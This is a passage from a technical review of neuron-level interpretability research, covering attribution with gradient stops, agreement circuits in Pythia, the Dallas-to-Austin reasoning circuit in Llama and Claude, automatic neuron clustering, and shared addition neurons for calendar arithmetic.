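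To measure the direct effect of neuron s on neuron t, Arora and colleagues stop the gradient at all MLPs between them, so that it passes only through the residual stream and attention. Without these stops, the score measures the total effect, which also includes every route through the neurons in between.

The invented network, without its backup neuron K, shows the difference. The contributions of O1 and O2 to logit A are 6 and 2.

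| Connection | Flow with stops (direct) | Flow without stops (total) | Drop in A when cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| G→O1 | 3 | 9 | 3 |
| M→O1 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| M→O2 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| G→O2 | 0 | 4 | no such connection |

Without stops, the flows for G→O1 and M→O1 both include the effect of G→M→O1. G→O2 has a flow of 4 although the two neurons aren't directly connected, because G affects O2 through M. These scores are correct as total effects but would be misleading as a map of the wiring. Even the direct flow for M→O2 is twice the drop from cutting the connection, because RelP counts O2's threshold separately. The direct flows match the three routes' contributions in the version without ReLUs.

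Arora and colleagues compared the methods on Llama by keeping only the strongest connections between the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons. RelP with stops gave the most faithful circuits, ahead of RelP without stops and integrated gradients. A likely reason is that, with total-effect scores, some of the limited number of connections go to pairs that influence each other only through a third neuron.

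According to the paper, the circuit with stops passed 80% faithfulness with about 10⁵ connections, or 10% of the candidates. These figures conflict with the paper's maximum of 5·10⁵ candidates, roughly the number of pairs among 1,000 neurons. Out of that maximum, 10⁵ connections would be 20%, and 10% would be 50,000 connections. Neurons in the same layer can't feed each other, so there are slightly fewer possible connections and the share is slightly higher. The 10% would be right if the calculation counted each pair in both directions. The paper also describes the circuit's completeness as "high", presumably meaning good, since the best value is 0.

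Whichever figure is right, the circuit is far from a chain. It has between 50,000 and 100,000 connections among at most 1,000 neurons, so each neuron feeds at least 50 to 100 others on average. It is also less clear how well the test supports individual connections than individual neurons, because the paper defines mean ablation for neurons and does not explain how to apply it to a single connection.

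### How the circuit changes during training

Studying a trained model shows its wiring at only one point in training. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) follows subject-verb agreement through the training of Pythia-1B, which has 16 layers, and ten versions of Pythia-410M trained from different random starting points. The main sentences it uses have a prepositional phrase between the subject and verb, as in "The guard near the doctors".

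They used RelP to rank neurons and then measured two effects. *Necessity* is the share of the model's preference for the correct verb that disappears when they set the neurons to their average activations. *Sufficiency* is how far the preference moves when they set the neurons to their activations from the sentence with the opposite subject number. A sufficiency of 100% means this moves the preference as far as changing the subject itself.

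At each stage of training, the researchers estimated how many neurons at the subject's position they needed to reach at least 50% on both measures. In Pythia-1B, the numbers were as follows:

| Training step | Neurons needed | Most important attention head |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 555 | layer 15, head 7 |
| 5,000 | 83 | layer 15, head 7 |
| 8,000 | 42 | layer 15, head 7 |
| 18,000 | 21 | layer 13, head 7 |
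| 50,000 | 41 | layer 13, head 7 |
| 143,000 | 31 | layer 13, head 7 |

The model already chose the right verbs in 99% of pairs at step 2,000, less than 2% of the way through training, and in 95% at the end. Its behavior barely changed while the number of neurons fell sharply and a different head took over. (Gemma 2B's main agreement head has the same number by coincidence.)

The Pythia-410M models mostly followed the same course. In eight of them, the count fell from several hundred at step 2,000 to between 6 and 58 at the end. In the other two, the count jumped again when training had sudden setbacks. The leading head changed in six of the ten.

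To find out which neurons worked through which head, Yao and colleagues replaced a neuron's activation at the subject with its activation from the opposite sentence and measured the effect. They repeated this while preventing one head from passing on the change. The part of the effect that disappeared had gone through that head. Early in training, the important neurons in Pythia-1B worked mainly through the head in layer 15. Later, many worked through both that head and the one in layer 13, and by the end most worked mainly through the one in layer 13. The same neurons often stayed important while their route to the verb changed.

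### Eighteen neurons in Pythia-1B

Yao and colleagues reduced the circuit in the fully trained Pythia-1B to the head in layer 13 and 18 neurons. Ten neurons at the subject's position feed the head, and eight at the final position receive its output. Together, the head and these neurons are 78% necessary and 83% sufficient. Using all the MLP neurons in the same layers and positions, about 6,000 times as many, raised these figures only to 83% and 88%.

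The ten subject neurons respond to plural nouns and are almost inactive on singular nouns and other words, so the model represents a singular subject by the lack of a plural signal. Of the eight later neurons, three promote the correct verb and five work against it. Replacing the activations of those five with their averages increased the preference for the correct verb by about 25%.

In Gemma 2B, a single neuron, 2069, promotes plural verbs when its activation is positive and singular verbs when it is negative. Pythia-1B uses separate neurons for plural and singular verbs. Neuron 1160 in layer 14 is active for plural subjects and promotes verbs like "are", and neuron 4146 in the same layer is active for singular subjects and promotes verbs like "is". The architecture may explain the difference, because Pythia's plain GELU neurons can't have large negative activations, whereas Gemma's gated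 neurons can.

As in Gemma, the signal between the two groups is simple. A single direction in the 256-dimensional output of Pythia's head accounted for essentially all of the head's effect on agreement.

The circuit also worked on 80 examples from Wikipedia, where it was 73% necessary and 82% sufficient. But sufficiency fell to 42% when an adverb came just before the verb, as in "The guard near the doctors often". Yao and colleagues suggest that the neurons at the final position may be specific to verbs that directly follow a noun.

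The 18 neurons are only one route in the mechanism. The researchers chose some of them by hand and left out the first layer's MLP, which may be where the model first computes the subject's number. They also left out a weaker head in layer 15 and the neurons at the preposition. By the end of training, the main head gets about half as much signal from the preposition's position as directly from the subject's, so the route through the preposition isn't negligible.

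Yao and colleagues also tested how much using direct or total effects changes which neurons are selected. Arora and colleagues stopped gradients at other MLPs only for connections, but Yao and colleagues did so when scoring neurons too. Stopping gradients during scoring underestimates the effect of neurons that work through later MLPs, whereas total-effect scores can count the same effect twice.

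In the finished Pythia-1B, direct scoring and total-effect scoring had 42 of their top 50 neurons in common, and all 18 neurons in the final circuit were in the top 35 of both rankings. The rankings differed much more further down, with only 356 neurons in common among the top 1,024. With both methods, the circuit became more concentrated during training. The top 16 neurons' share of the larger set's added necessity rose from 12% at step 2,000 to 52% at the end with direct scoring, and from 11% to 55% with total-effect scoring. The strongest neurons are therefore fairly easy to identify by either method, but whether a weaker neuron belongs to the circuit depends heavily on whether one counts direct or total effects.

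## From Dallas to Austin in Llama 3.1 8B

Answering the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" requires knowing that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin. A language model could use one fact and then the other, or it could have memorised that "capital" and "Dallas" go with "Austin". If it uses both facts, some of its neurons should represent Texas, even though the word isn't in the question, and changing those neurons should change the answer.

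Arora and colleagues looked for such neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the chat version of the model in which they traced verb agreement. They wrote 50 questions of this form about different cities and began the model's reply with "Answer:" so the next token would start the answer.

### Which neurons get into the graph

The researchers again scored neurons with RelP, but made two changes. They compared each neuron's activation with zero instead of with its activation on a matching question, and they traced back from the sum of the model's five highest logits instead of the difference between two logits. They kept every neuron whose score was at least 0.005 times this sum, which left 257 neurons for the Dallas question.

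Because the score is based on the sum of the five logits, the graph is more likely to include neurons that support any plausible answer, and it can miss neurons that decide between them. In *ADAG*'s later tests of the same question, the five likeliest tokens were usually "Austin", "Texas", "The", "Oklahoma" and "Dallas". A neuron that adds 1 to all five logits gets a score of 5 without changing which token is likeliest. If a neuron instead adds 2 to "Austin" and subtracts 2 from "Texas", its score is 0, even though it widens Austin's lead over Texas by 4.

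Arora and colleagues also removed 12 neurons from their graphs by hand, each in a different layer between layer 2 and layer 23. These neurons had appeared in every dataset they traced, at many token positions. Because the neurons are always active, the researchers judged that they seemed to carry no useful information about the task. The researchers don't report the neurons' scores. The neurons must have passed the threshold to appear in the graphs, but they may not have scored near the top or passed on every question.

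These neurons were probably included because their activations were compared with zero. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 on every text and a gradient of 0.4. Its score is 1.2 when compared with zero, but 0 when compared with a question about Oakland, where its activation is also 3.

Leaving such neurons out makes sense if the aim is to find what is special about the Dallas question, but it doesn't show that the model can answer without them. Yavuz's experiment with capitals showed that an answer can depend on neurons whose activations hardly vary. The 12 neurons were still active in the model throughout these experiments, so any path through one of them exists in Llama but is missing from the graph.

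### Six groups and one route

The researchers interpreted the remaining neurons using descriptions from an automated system. It had generated 20 candidates for each neuron and kept the one that best helped another model predict the neuron's activations. The researchers picked out 23 neurons with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups. In the table, L5/N8659+ means neuron 8659 in layer 5 when its activation is positive.

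| Group | Neurons |
|---|---|
| Dallas | L0/N12136−, L5/N8659+ |
| State | L0/N9296−, L2/N5246+, L4/N604−, L19/N4478+, L21/N5790−, L21/N12118− |
| Capital | L3/N14335−, L4/N13489−, L13/N4038+, L16/N13326−, L19/N2520−, L20/N3520+ |
| Texas | L6/N10965−, L21/N3093+ |
| Say a capital | L17/N3663+, L21/N4924−, L23/N2709−, L23/N8079− |
| Say Austin | L30/N8371+, L31/N4876+, L31/N6705+ |

The group names describe the neurons only roughly. Of the two "Dallas" neurons, L0/N12136 responds mainly to Houston and L5/N8659 to various places in Texas, so the second could just as well belong to the "Texas" group. The description of L30/N8371, a "say Austin" neuron, is about words ending in "un". L19/N2520, in the "capital" group, responds to Washington, D.C.

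In one possible path from the question to the answer, the word "Dallas" activates L5/N8659, which helps to activate L6/N10965 in the next layer. That neuron contributes to L21/N3093, the other "Texas" neuron, which contributes to L31/N4876 in the last layer and, through it, to the logits. At some point on this path, attention heads have to carry the signal from the question to the end of the prompt.

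This chain is only a candidate, because the published circuit diagram is schematic and the list of neurons has no scores for connections between individual pairs. The order of the layers alone allows 18 chains from a "Dallas" neuron through one or both "Texas" neurons to a "say Austin" neuron. The "say Austin" neurons also need input about capitals, or they would promote "Austin" whenever a text mentioned Texas.

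### Steering the groups

To test each group, Arora and colleagues multiplied the activations of all its neurons by a single number between −4 and 4, chosen for that group, and looked at the model's most likely next tokens. A negative multiplier is a stronger intervention than ablation. For example, a multiplier of −4 changes an activation of 2 to −8, so the neuron writes four times its usual vector in the opposite direction, which may never happen on ordinary text.

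Suppression changed the top answer for five of the six groups: "Dallas", "capital", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". The researchers report that each change fitted the group's presumed role. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, for example, Llama named a different state's capital. They expected suppressing "say a capital" to stop the model from naming any capital.

The "state" group didn't change the top answer, even though its neurons had a high attribution score and a sensible description, and there are six of them compared with two in the "Texas" group. The word "state" may add little to a question that already mentions a capital and an American city. Other neurons among the 257 may carry the same information, or later layers may compensate, as in the Hydra effect. The "state" neurons may also have passed the threshold by raising "Austin" and "Texas" together.

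The other five results are good evidence that the groups affect the answer, but weaker evidence for the arrows between groups, because the experiment measured the model's output and not how suppressing "Dallas" changed the "Texas" neurons.

### One neuron and fifty capitals

Within the "say a capital" group, L23/N8079 had the highest attribution score. Its description refers to the word "is" in statements about state capitals. The researchers multiplied its activation by values from 0 to 2 on all 50 questions and recorded the probabilities of the capital, the state and the city in the question. On most questions, scaling this one neuron could change the top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas".

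This is a large effect for one neuron. But the same neuron works for Texas, California and Georgia, so it can't be what tells the model that the capital of Texas is Austin. Invented logits show how it could have this effect without containing any facts about particular states:

| | Austin | Sacramento | Texas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added by neurons that represent Texas | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| Added by the "say a capital" neuron | 3 | 3 | 0 |
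| Total | 7 | 3 | 5 |

Austin leads by 2 with the neuron, but Texas leads by 1 without it. The neuron raises all capitals equally, and the link between Texas and Austin is entirely in the first row, which is the same in both cases.

Arora and colleagues take the result as evidence that Llama maps states to their capitals in its hidden layers. The experiment more directly supports the narrower claim that L23/N8079 helps determine whether the answer is a capital or a state. It could do this by raising the logits of all capitals, as in the table. It could also be a gate neuron for later neurons, such as those in the "say Austin" group, which might act only when they receive both a Texas signal and a capital signal. One could distinguish these two possibilities by cutting the neuron's connections to later MLPs while leaving its direct effect on the logits intact.

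"Texas" becoming the top answer shows that Llama has identified the state, but not that it used the state to find Austin. The model could have linked Dallas to Texas and to Austin separately. Ruling this out requires changing the model's representation of the state and checking whether the capital changes too.

### The same question in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic had already done that experiment in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They traced the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that the company released in October 2024. The six groups in Llama match categories from their study.

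Instead of neurons, they used the features of a cross-layer transcoder, about 30 million of them across all layers. The method, from *Circuit Tracing*, has four steps:

1. Replace the model's MLPs with the transcoder.
2. Add an *error node* wherever the transcoder's result differs from the real MLP's result on this prompt, and keep the attention patterns from the real model. The combined system then gives the same output as the original.
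3. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output, and delete the features and connections that contribute little. The result is an *attribution graph*.
4. Group features with related meanings and similar roles by hand into "supernodes", and draw arrows between the groups.

In the resulting graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, "capital" features activate "say a capital" features, and both the "Texas" and "say a capital" features activate "say Austin". Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model reasons in two steps. They also found a direct path from Dallas to Austin that works alongside the path through Texas. The two explanations are therefore compatible, and Claude seems to use both mechanisms.

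They tested the graph on the real model by setting groups of features to negative multiples of their usual activations. Unlike the steering experiments in Llama, these tests also measured the effects on other groups:

| Inhibited group | Texas features | "Say a capital" features | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | weaker | largely unchanged | other state capitals |
| Capital | largely unchanged | weaker | not reported in the text |
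| Say a capital | not reported in the text | inhibited directly | something other than a capital |

The first two rows support the idea of two separate lines, because each intervention weakened one line but not the other. Some of the agreement with the graph's predictions is automatic, because the intervention holds the layers before a chosen point at values calculated from the graph. Direct effects within those layers therefore have to match, so Lindsey and colleagues give the most weight to the model's actual answers.

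The best evidence for the Texas step comes from swapping features. The researchers ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and identified the features for California. When they inhibited the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, Claude answered "Sacramento". It is hard to see how disrupting the model would be enough to produce the capital of California, although inhibiting a group of features might change the answer that way.

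The swap doesn't measure how much the shortcut normally contributes, because a strong enough California signal could overcome the shortcut. The researchers needed a stronger signal to change the answer in some other swaps, typically when the substitute was not a US state.

Error nodes also make the balance between the two routes uncertain. They have no interpretation, and the graph treats them as fixed features of the prompt. If part of Dallas's influence on Texas passes through something the transcoder missed, the graph attributes that part to an error node, and the route through Texas looks weaker than it is. Cross-layer features can also hide intermediate steps, as in the study of years, so part of the shortcut that bypasses Texas in the graph may pass through Texas in Claude.

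A neuron graph has no error nodes, but the six-group picture of Llama omits 234 of the 257 neurons that passed the threshold, along with everything below the threshold. Arora and colleagues knew Anthropic's categories when they chose the other 23 neurons, which makes the close match between the two studies less surprising. The Dallas prompt was also not a typical case for Anthropic's method, since Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

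### Grouping neurons automatically

Choosing groups by hand is slow and leaves room for wishful thinking. *ADAG* replaces this step with a calculation based on what each neuron responds to and what it does to the output. For each neuron on each prompt, the method computes two lists of numbers, which together make up an *attribution profile*:

- how much each token of the prompt contributes to the neuron's activation
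- how much the neuron contributes to each of the five highest logits

Both lists include effects through other neurons and through attention. Including these effects is meant to improve on the usual evidence, a neuron's top-activating texts and logit lens reading, which only show what happens at the neuron's own position. In Llama, the eight preceding tokens were enough to explain a neuron's activation only in the first three layers. The layer-0 neuron that contributed most to a prediction was at an earlier token position more than half the time.

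To compare two neurons, the method calculates the cosine similarity of their input lists and of their output lists, and replaces negative values with zero. If the two similarities are a and b, the combined score is their harmonic mean:

> similarity = 2ab / (a + b)

If a is 0.9 and b is 0.1, the score is 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.5. Neurons therefore count as similar only if they both respond to the same tokens and have similar effects. This keeps a neuron that promotes Austin apart from one that suppresses it, even if "Dallas" activates both. The method averages the scores over all the prompts in which both neurons appear, then groups the neurons using a standard algorithm called spectral clustering. The researchers set the number of groups, which was 64 for the capitals questions.

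With 64 groups, almost no pairs of neurons in the same group had entirely opposite effects on the logits, compared with 10.3% of pairs under k-means, a simpler clustering method. The groups were also much more even in size than those from k-means. The silhouette score, which compares a neuron's distance from its own group with its distance from the nearest other group, was 0.19 on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with 0.02 for k-means. A score of 0.19 is still low, so the groups were not sharply separated and many neurons must lie close to a boundary.

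A language model then describes each group. A second model predicts the group's profile from the description, and the description's score is the correlation between the predicted and real profiles. The researchers tested this on the hand-made groups for the Dallas question, which were the original six plus "location" and "say a location". The automatic descriptions of what activates a group scored about the same as a human expert's (0.774 against 0.779), and those of its effects on the output scored higher (0.812 against 0.648). The comparison somewhat favors the automatic descriptions, because each was the best of 20 attempts according to the same scoring system.

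### Removing the automatic groups

Setting each group's activations to zero was more informative. Without any intervention, Llama gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Of the 25 groups tested on this question, only one changed the top answer when zeroed. Its label is "capital city first token", and with it zeroed the model answered "Texas" with a probability of 93.4%, much as it did when the researchers scaled L23/N8079.

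The same group had a similar effect on two other questions, but the groups for particular cities and states varied widely:

| Correct answer | After removing "capital city first token" | After removing the group labelled with the city and state |
|---|---|---|
| Austin | Texas 93.4% | Austin 52.7%, Oklahoma 22.1%, Atlanta 11.8% |
| Sacramento | California 87.1% | Sacramento 89.1%, "Los" 7.3% |
| Atlanta | Georgia 96.5% | Georgia 75.8%, Atlanta 5.5%, Columbia 4.9% |

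Removing the "Dallas Texas" group roughly halved the probability of Austin, but Austin remained the top answer. In the earlier experiment, steering just two "Texas" neurons replaced Austin with another answer. That experiment could use negative multipliers, so the "Texas" neurons may have actively lowered Austin's probability instead of just no longer raising it. The model seems to have other ways to reach Austin without the "Dallas Texas" group, which could include other Texas neurons, a shortcut like the one in Claude, or compensation by later layers.

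Removing the California group had little effect, but the group may be mislabeled. Its label is "Los Angeles California" in one table and "state tokens" in another, and according to its longer description, it promotes the names of many states.

Llama apparently gets the third question wrong by default. Removing any of several groups had almost no effect, leaving "Georgia" at about 63% and "Atlanta" at about 34%. Removing a group labelled "state name bias" made "Atlanta" the top answer, with 43.6% against 34.0% for "Georgia". The state and its capital thus seem to compete as answers to these questions, and removing the right group can shift probability toward either one.

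Qwen3 32B, a larger model, relied more heavily on a single city-and-state group. It gave "Austin" a probability of nearly 100%, and removing a group labelled "Austin Dallas capital" reduced this to 2.6%. The most likely tokens were then "O", probably the start of "Oklahoma City", and "S".

### What grouping can hide

Anthropic's graph and the hand-sorted Llama circuit separate Dallas from Texas, but the automatic method put them in one group, judging by the group's label. This follows from how the method measures similarity. A neuron that detects Dallas and a neuron that represents Texas both get their input from the word "Dallas", and both raise the logits of "Texas" and "Austin". Their profiles can therefore be nearly identical even if the first neuron affects the output only through the second.

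The five-neuron network, without its backup neuron K, has the same problem. All of its neurons get their input from the same place, so only their contributions to the output differ:

| Neuron | Contribution to logit A | Contribution to logit B | Similarity to M's contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| G | 13 | 8 | 0.99 |
| M | 10 | 8 | 1 |
| O1 | 6 | 0 | 0.78 |
| O2 | 2 | 4 | 0.91 |

G and M are the most similar pair, so dividing the diagram into three groups would probably put them together. It would then have one arrow from the G–M group to O1, although G reaches O1 both directly and through M. Similarly, an arrow from a "Dallas Texas" group to a "say Austin" group can't show whether the signal passed through Texas or went directly from Dallas.

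The method also assigns each neuron to exactly one group, which is awkward when an intermediate neuron feeds output neurons in different groups. For example, M feeds both O1 and O2. Removing O2 alone lowers logit A from 8 to 6. If M is in O2's group, removing the group lowers A to 0, because O1 also loses its input from M. O2's group then appears responsible for all of A, although most of the drop comes from M's connection to O1, which is in a different group. Moving M into O1's group would reduce the apparent effect of O2's group from 8 to 2 without changing the network.

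None of the three clustering measures in *ADAG* detects this, since they measure how similar a group's neurons are, how even the group sizes are, and how often neurons with opposite effects are grouped together. Checking whether a group's effect depends on which group a neuron like M was put in would require repeating the ablation with that neuron left intact, or cutting its connections to each of the other groups separately.

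## The same 28 neurons add numbers, months, weekdays and hours

The same intermediate neuron can contribute to several tasks as well as several output tokens. GPT-2 appeared to reuse its circuit for comparing years on prices and number sequences, but that evidence concerned attention heads and whole MLPs. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B reuses individual neurons. When the model answers "What month is six months after August?", it first adds 6 and 8 to get 14, because August is the eighth month, and later converts 14 to February. Just 28 neurons in layer 18 perform most of the MLP's part of the addition, and Llama uses the same neurons for weekdays, hours and ordinary sums.

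### Adding instead of going round the calendar

Llama could instead have found the answer by moving six steps around a circle of months, without representing the number 14. Earlier studies found that language models represent months and weekdays as points on a circle, and Llama has such a circle at the word "August".

The model's mistakes are evidence against this. Feucht and colleagues tested every starting month, weekday and hour with offsets of up to two full cycles, such as 24 months. When the answer fell within the same cycle, as in "three months after June", Llama answered all the month and hour questions and 95% of the weekday questions correctly. When the count ran past December, Sunday or 23:00, accuracy fell to 55% for months, 65% for weekdays and 61% for hours. A circle has no starting point, so crossing from December to January should be no harder than crossing from June to July.

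The researchers also looked for the calendar circle at the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. They could not reliably find it there before layers 22 to 25, although the answer was already present after layer 18.

### Finding where the two inputs combine

To locate the calculation, the researchers used *distributed alignment search* (DAS). It looks for a subspace, a small set of directions in the residual stream's 4,096 dimensions, that holds one particular piece of information.

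Take the prompts "six months after October" and "two months after April". If a subspace holds the starting month and nothing else, copying its contents from the October prompt into the April prompt should make the model answer "December", two months after October. The copying step is

> new stream = old stream + R Rᵀ (stream on the other prompt − old stream)

The columns of R are the chosen directions, so R Rᵀ keeps only the part of the difference that lies along them. DAS keeps the model's weights fixed and adjusts R by gradient descent to make the copying produce the predicted answers as often as possible. The success rate on new pairs of prompts is called *interchange intervention accuracy*.

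Feucht and colleagues trained separate subspaces for the starting point, the offset and the answer, at the last token and for each task separately. They used up to 8 directions for months and weekdays, and up to 16 for hours and addition. The results around the MLP of layer 18 were:

| Task | Starting point, before the MLP | Offset, before the MLP | Answer, after the MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
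| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Addition | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% |

Immediately after this MLP, the success rate for changing the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points. One can therefore change the month without the offset before the MLP, but mostly only the result afterwards. This suggests that the MLP combines the month and the offset.

For ordinary addition, the starting point and offset are the two numbers being added, and DAS separated them much less well. Llama may have partly combined them before layer 18, so the later steps can be the same in all four tasks even if the earlier ones differ.

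DAS searches for directions that make the intervention work, so a high score is weaker evidence than it would be for a component chosen in advance. Using the subspaces for something they were not trained to do is a harder test.

### Moving a sum from one task to another

If Llama represents "six months after August" as 14, its state on that prompt should be interchangeable with its state on "6+8=". The researchers tested this by copying the state from one task to another within the combined answer subspaces of both tasks. They had trained each subspace on a single task, never on swaps between tasks.

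Copying from "6+8=" into a months prompt should produce "February". With copying at layer 18, the model gave the predicted answer at least 40% of the time on each of the three calendar and clock tasks. For months, the rate was about as high as Llama's normal accuracy on sums of the same size. The model didn't answer "14", so something else in the months prompt must cause later layers to turn the number into a month.

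Copying in the other direction, from "six months after August" into an addition prompt, should produce "14" (6 + 8). This worked in over 60% of cases, counting answers exactly 100 too high as correct. It never raised the probability of a month name. Month questions with sums of 3 and 15 both have the answer March, but copying from them into the addition prompt produced different numbers.

The same experiment helps explain the model's mistakes. In 63% of the months questions that Llama got wrong, such as "twenty months after October", the copied state still gave the correct sum (30 in this example), so Llama had added correctly but failed to convert the sum to a month.

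Weekdays fit this pattern less well. The copied sums were consistently 4 too high, as if Monday were day 5 instead of day 1. In another experiment, the results were most consistent when Saturday counted as 0, which would make Monday day 2. Feucht and colleagues call this messy and don't claim to know how Llama numbers the weekdays.

### Choosing neurons by what they write

The next step was to find the neurons that produce the sum. For each neuron in layer 18, the researchers calculated how much of its written vector lies in the answer subspace:

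> write score = length of the part of w_down inside the subspace / length of w_down

A score of 1 means the vector lies entirely in the subspace, and 0 means it is perpendicular to the subspace. A random vector in 4,096 dimensions would typically score about 0.06 for a subspace of 16 directions. The researchers chose a threshold of 0.4 by eye, from the distribution of scores for addition. The neurons that passed it numbered 16 for months, 15 for weekdays, 26 for hours and 28 for addition. Every neuron selected for months, weekdays or hours was also one of the 28 addition neurons, except for one hours neuron, which the researchers left out.

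The counts for months and weekdays may be lower only because their subspaces had 8 directions, whereas those for hours and addition had 16, and a larger subspace can contain more of any vector. But the neurons missing from the smaller sets are mainly those that help represent large numbers, which months and weekdays hardly need.

The write score depends on the weights and the subspace, and not on whether a neuron is active. Ablation supplies that missing evidence. The table shows accuracy for offsets of up to one full cycle, and for sums of two numbers from 1 to 100:

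| Task | Intact model | Only the 28 neurons kept in layer 18's MLP | The 28 neurons set to zero | Signs of the 28 flipped | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 91.8% | 89.8% | 40.8% | 20.4% | 14.3% |
| Months | 81.3% | 77.8% | 36.8% | 14.6% | 8.3% |
| Hours | 93.1% | 80.6% | 50.7% | 16.3% | 4.2% |
| Addition | 94.6% | 86.4% | 24.1% | 3.0% | 0.5% |

Removing the layer's other 14,308 neurons lowers addition accuracy only from about 95% to 86%, so the 28 neurons are nearly enough for addition within this one MLP. Most of the new errors come from sums of two large numbers, probably because the threshold excluded some neurons that matter for them. Because every test left the other layers intact, the results don't show that the 28 neurons form a complete addition circuit.

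With the 28 neurons set to zero, Llama still did much better than chance. It correctly answered half of the hours questions and a quarter of the sums, so other neurons or layers must be able to supply part of the result. Zeroing the 28 also lowered accuracy from 95% to 50% on differently worded questions, which asked what day it would be in a given number of days.

### Why one sum needs several periods

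Most of the 28 neurons respond to sums in a repeating pattern. Neuron 8409, for example, has a period of 10. It responds to "seven hours after 06:00" (a sum of 13), "seventeen hours after 16:00" (33) and "seven months after June" (13, counting June as 6). The researchers grouped the neurons by period, using periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, which fit a base-10 number system better than a 12-month year or a 7-day week.

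Each period corresponds to a circle. On the circle for period 10, the sum 22 has the same position as 2, 12 and 32, while 27 is directly opposite. A pair of directions in the residual stream represents each circle, and the positions are

> cos(2π × sum / period) and sin(2π × sum / period)

Such pairs are called *Fourier features*. The neurons in each group write vectors whose sum points to the right position on that group's circle. For the prompt "four hours after 18:00", the groups together encode 22.

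One circle with a period of 100 would be enough to distinguish all sums below 100, but neighboring sums would be very close together. A simple scoring rule shows what the shorter periods add. Suppose that each circle gives a possible answer a score equal to the cosine of its angle from 22, so that the same position scores 1 and the opposite one −1:

| Possible answer | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 20 | Period 50 | Period 100 | Total |
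|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| 23 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.998 | 3.06 |
| 32 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 3.12 |
| 42 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 3.50 |
| 122 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |

The correct answer beats 23 by 0.002 with only period 100, and by almost 3 with all six periods. The short periods separate neighboring numbers, and the long ones separate numbers with the same last digit. This example weights the circles equally, but Llama doesn't have to.

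Only two neurons have a period of 2. Neuron 10297 is active when one addend is even and the other is odd, which makes the sum odd. Neuron 1712 is active when both addends are even, which makes the sum even. The vectors they write point in almost the same direction within the answer subspace, but neuron 1712's activation is always negative, so the two neurons have opposite effects. When Feucht and colleagues zeroed only these two, probability shifted from the correct month to its neighbors. Dropping period 2 in the table has the same effect, cutting the correct answer's lead over 23 from 2.94 to 0.94.

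The last row of the table may help to explain the answers that were 100 too high, which the researchers call an "echo". When they copied "six months after August" into an addition prompt, the probability of 114 rose along with that of 14, and sometimes 114 became more likely than 14. The researchers suggest that Llama doesn't represent the hundreds digit for calendar questions because they never require it. The six periods can't distinguish 14 from 114 either, because 100 is a multiple of each, so Llama must use some other signal to do this on ordinary sums.

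### How one neuron combines two inputs

Gated neurons are well suited to this kind of addition. Adding two angles requires multiplication, as in

> cos(x + y) = cos x × cos y − sin x × sin y

and a gated neuron multiplies two readings of the stream. In 17 of the 28 neurons, the gate input mainly followed one of the two numbers and the up input mainly followed the other, at least on the hours task. The gate input of neuron 8887, for instance, is high when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and its up input responds when the offset is 1, 6, 11 and so on. The product is therefore large for combinations whose sum leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 5.

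The other neurons read both numbers through both inputs, as all 28 did on ordinary addition. This fits the DAS result that the two numbers in ordinary addition were already hard to separate before the MLP. The same neurons take part in all four tasks, but the form of their inputs differs slightly.

### Steering the sum

To check that later layers use the circles, the researchers trained linear probes on ordinary addition to read the position on each circle. They then used the probes' directions to change the sum in other tasks. Setting the positions to those for 6 on a months prompt should make Llama answer "June", whatever the question was.

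On average, steering worked in all four tasks. This is good evidence that the model uses the circles, since the probes had never been trained on months, weekdays or hours. But the researchers had to make each arrow ten times its usual length. They take this to mean that the features alone may not fully override later computation. For example, Llama may still have access to the original inputs or to parts of the sum that the probes missed. Results also varied between prompts, with steering mostly succeeding on "seven months after January" and largely failing on "three months after January".

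The copying experiments are better evidence for how Llama normally works, because they used activations at their natural size.

### Building the sum and writing the answer in GPT-J

The 28 neurons seem to be intermediates. If they wrote the names of months directly, copying the state from a months prompt into an addition prompt should have made some month more likely, and it never did. But the copied subspace might not have captured such an effect, and Feucht and colleagues did not measure the neurons' direct effects on the logits.

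*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) used direct effects to separate these roles in GPT-J, an older 6-billion-parameter model without gated neurons. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that GPT-J represents a number on circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100 and on a straight line along which larger numbers lie further out, a combination they call a helix. Such a line could separate 14 from 114, although GPT-J's representation changes abruptly at 100.

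To test the helix, they ran GPT-J on a sum with the wrong first number and replaced the residual stream at that number with a helix fitted to the right one. This raised the correct answer's logit by up to 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they restored the whole vector. Their account of the calculation has three main stages:

1. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the two numbers to the last token.
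2. MLPs 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for the sum.
3. MLPs 19 to 27 and a few heads read that helix and raise the logit of the answer.

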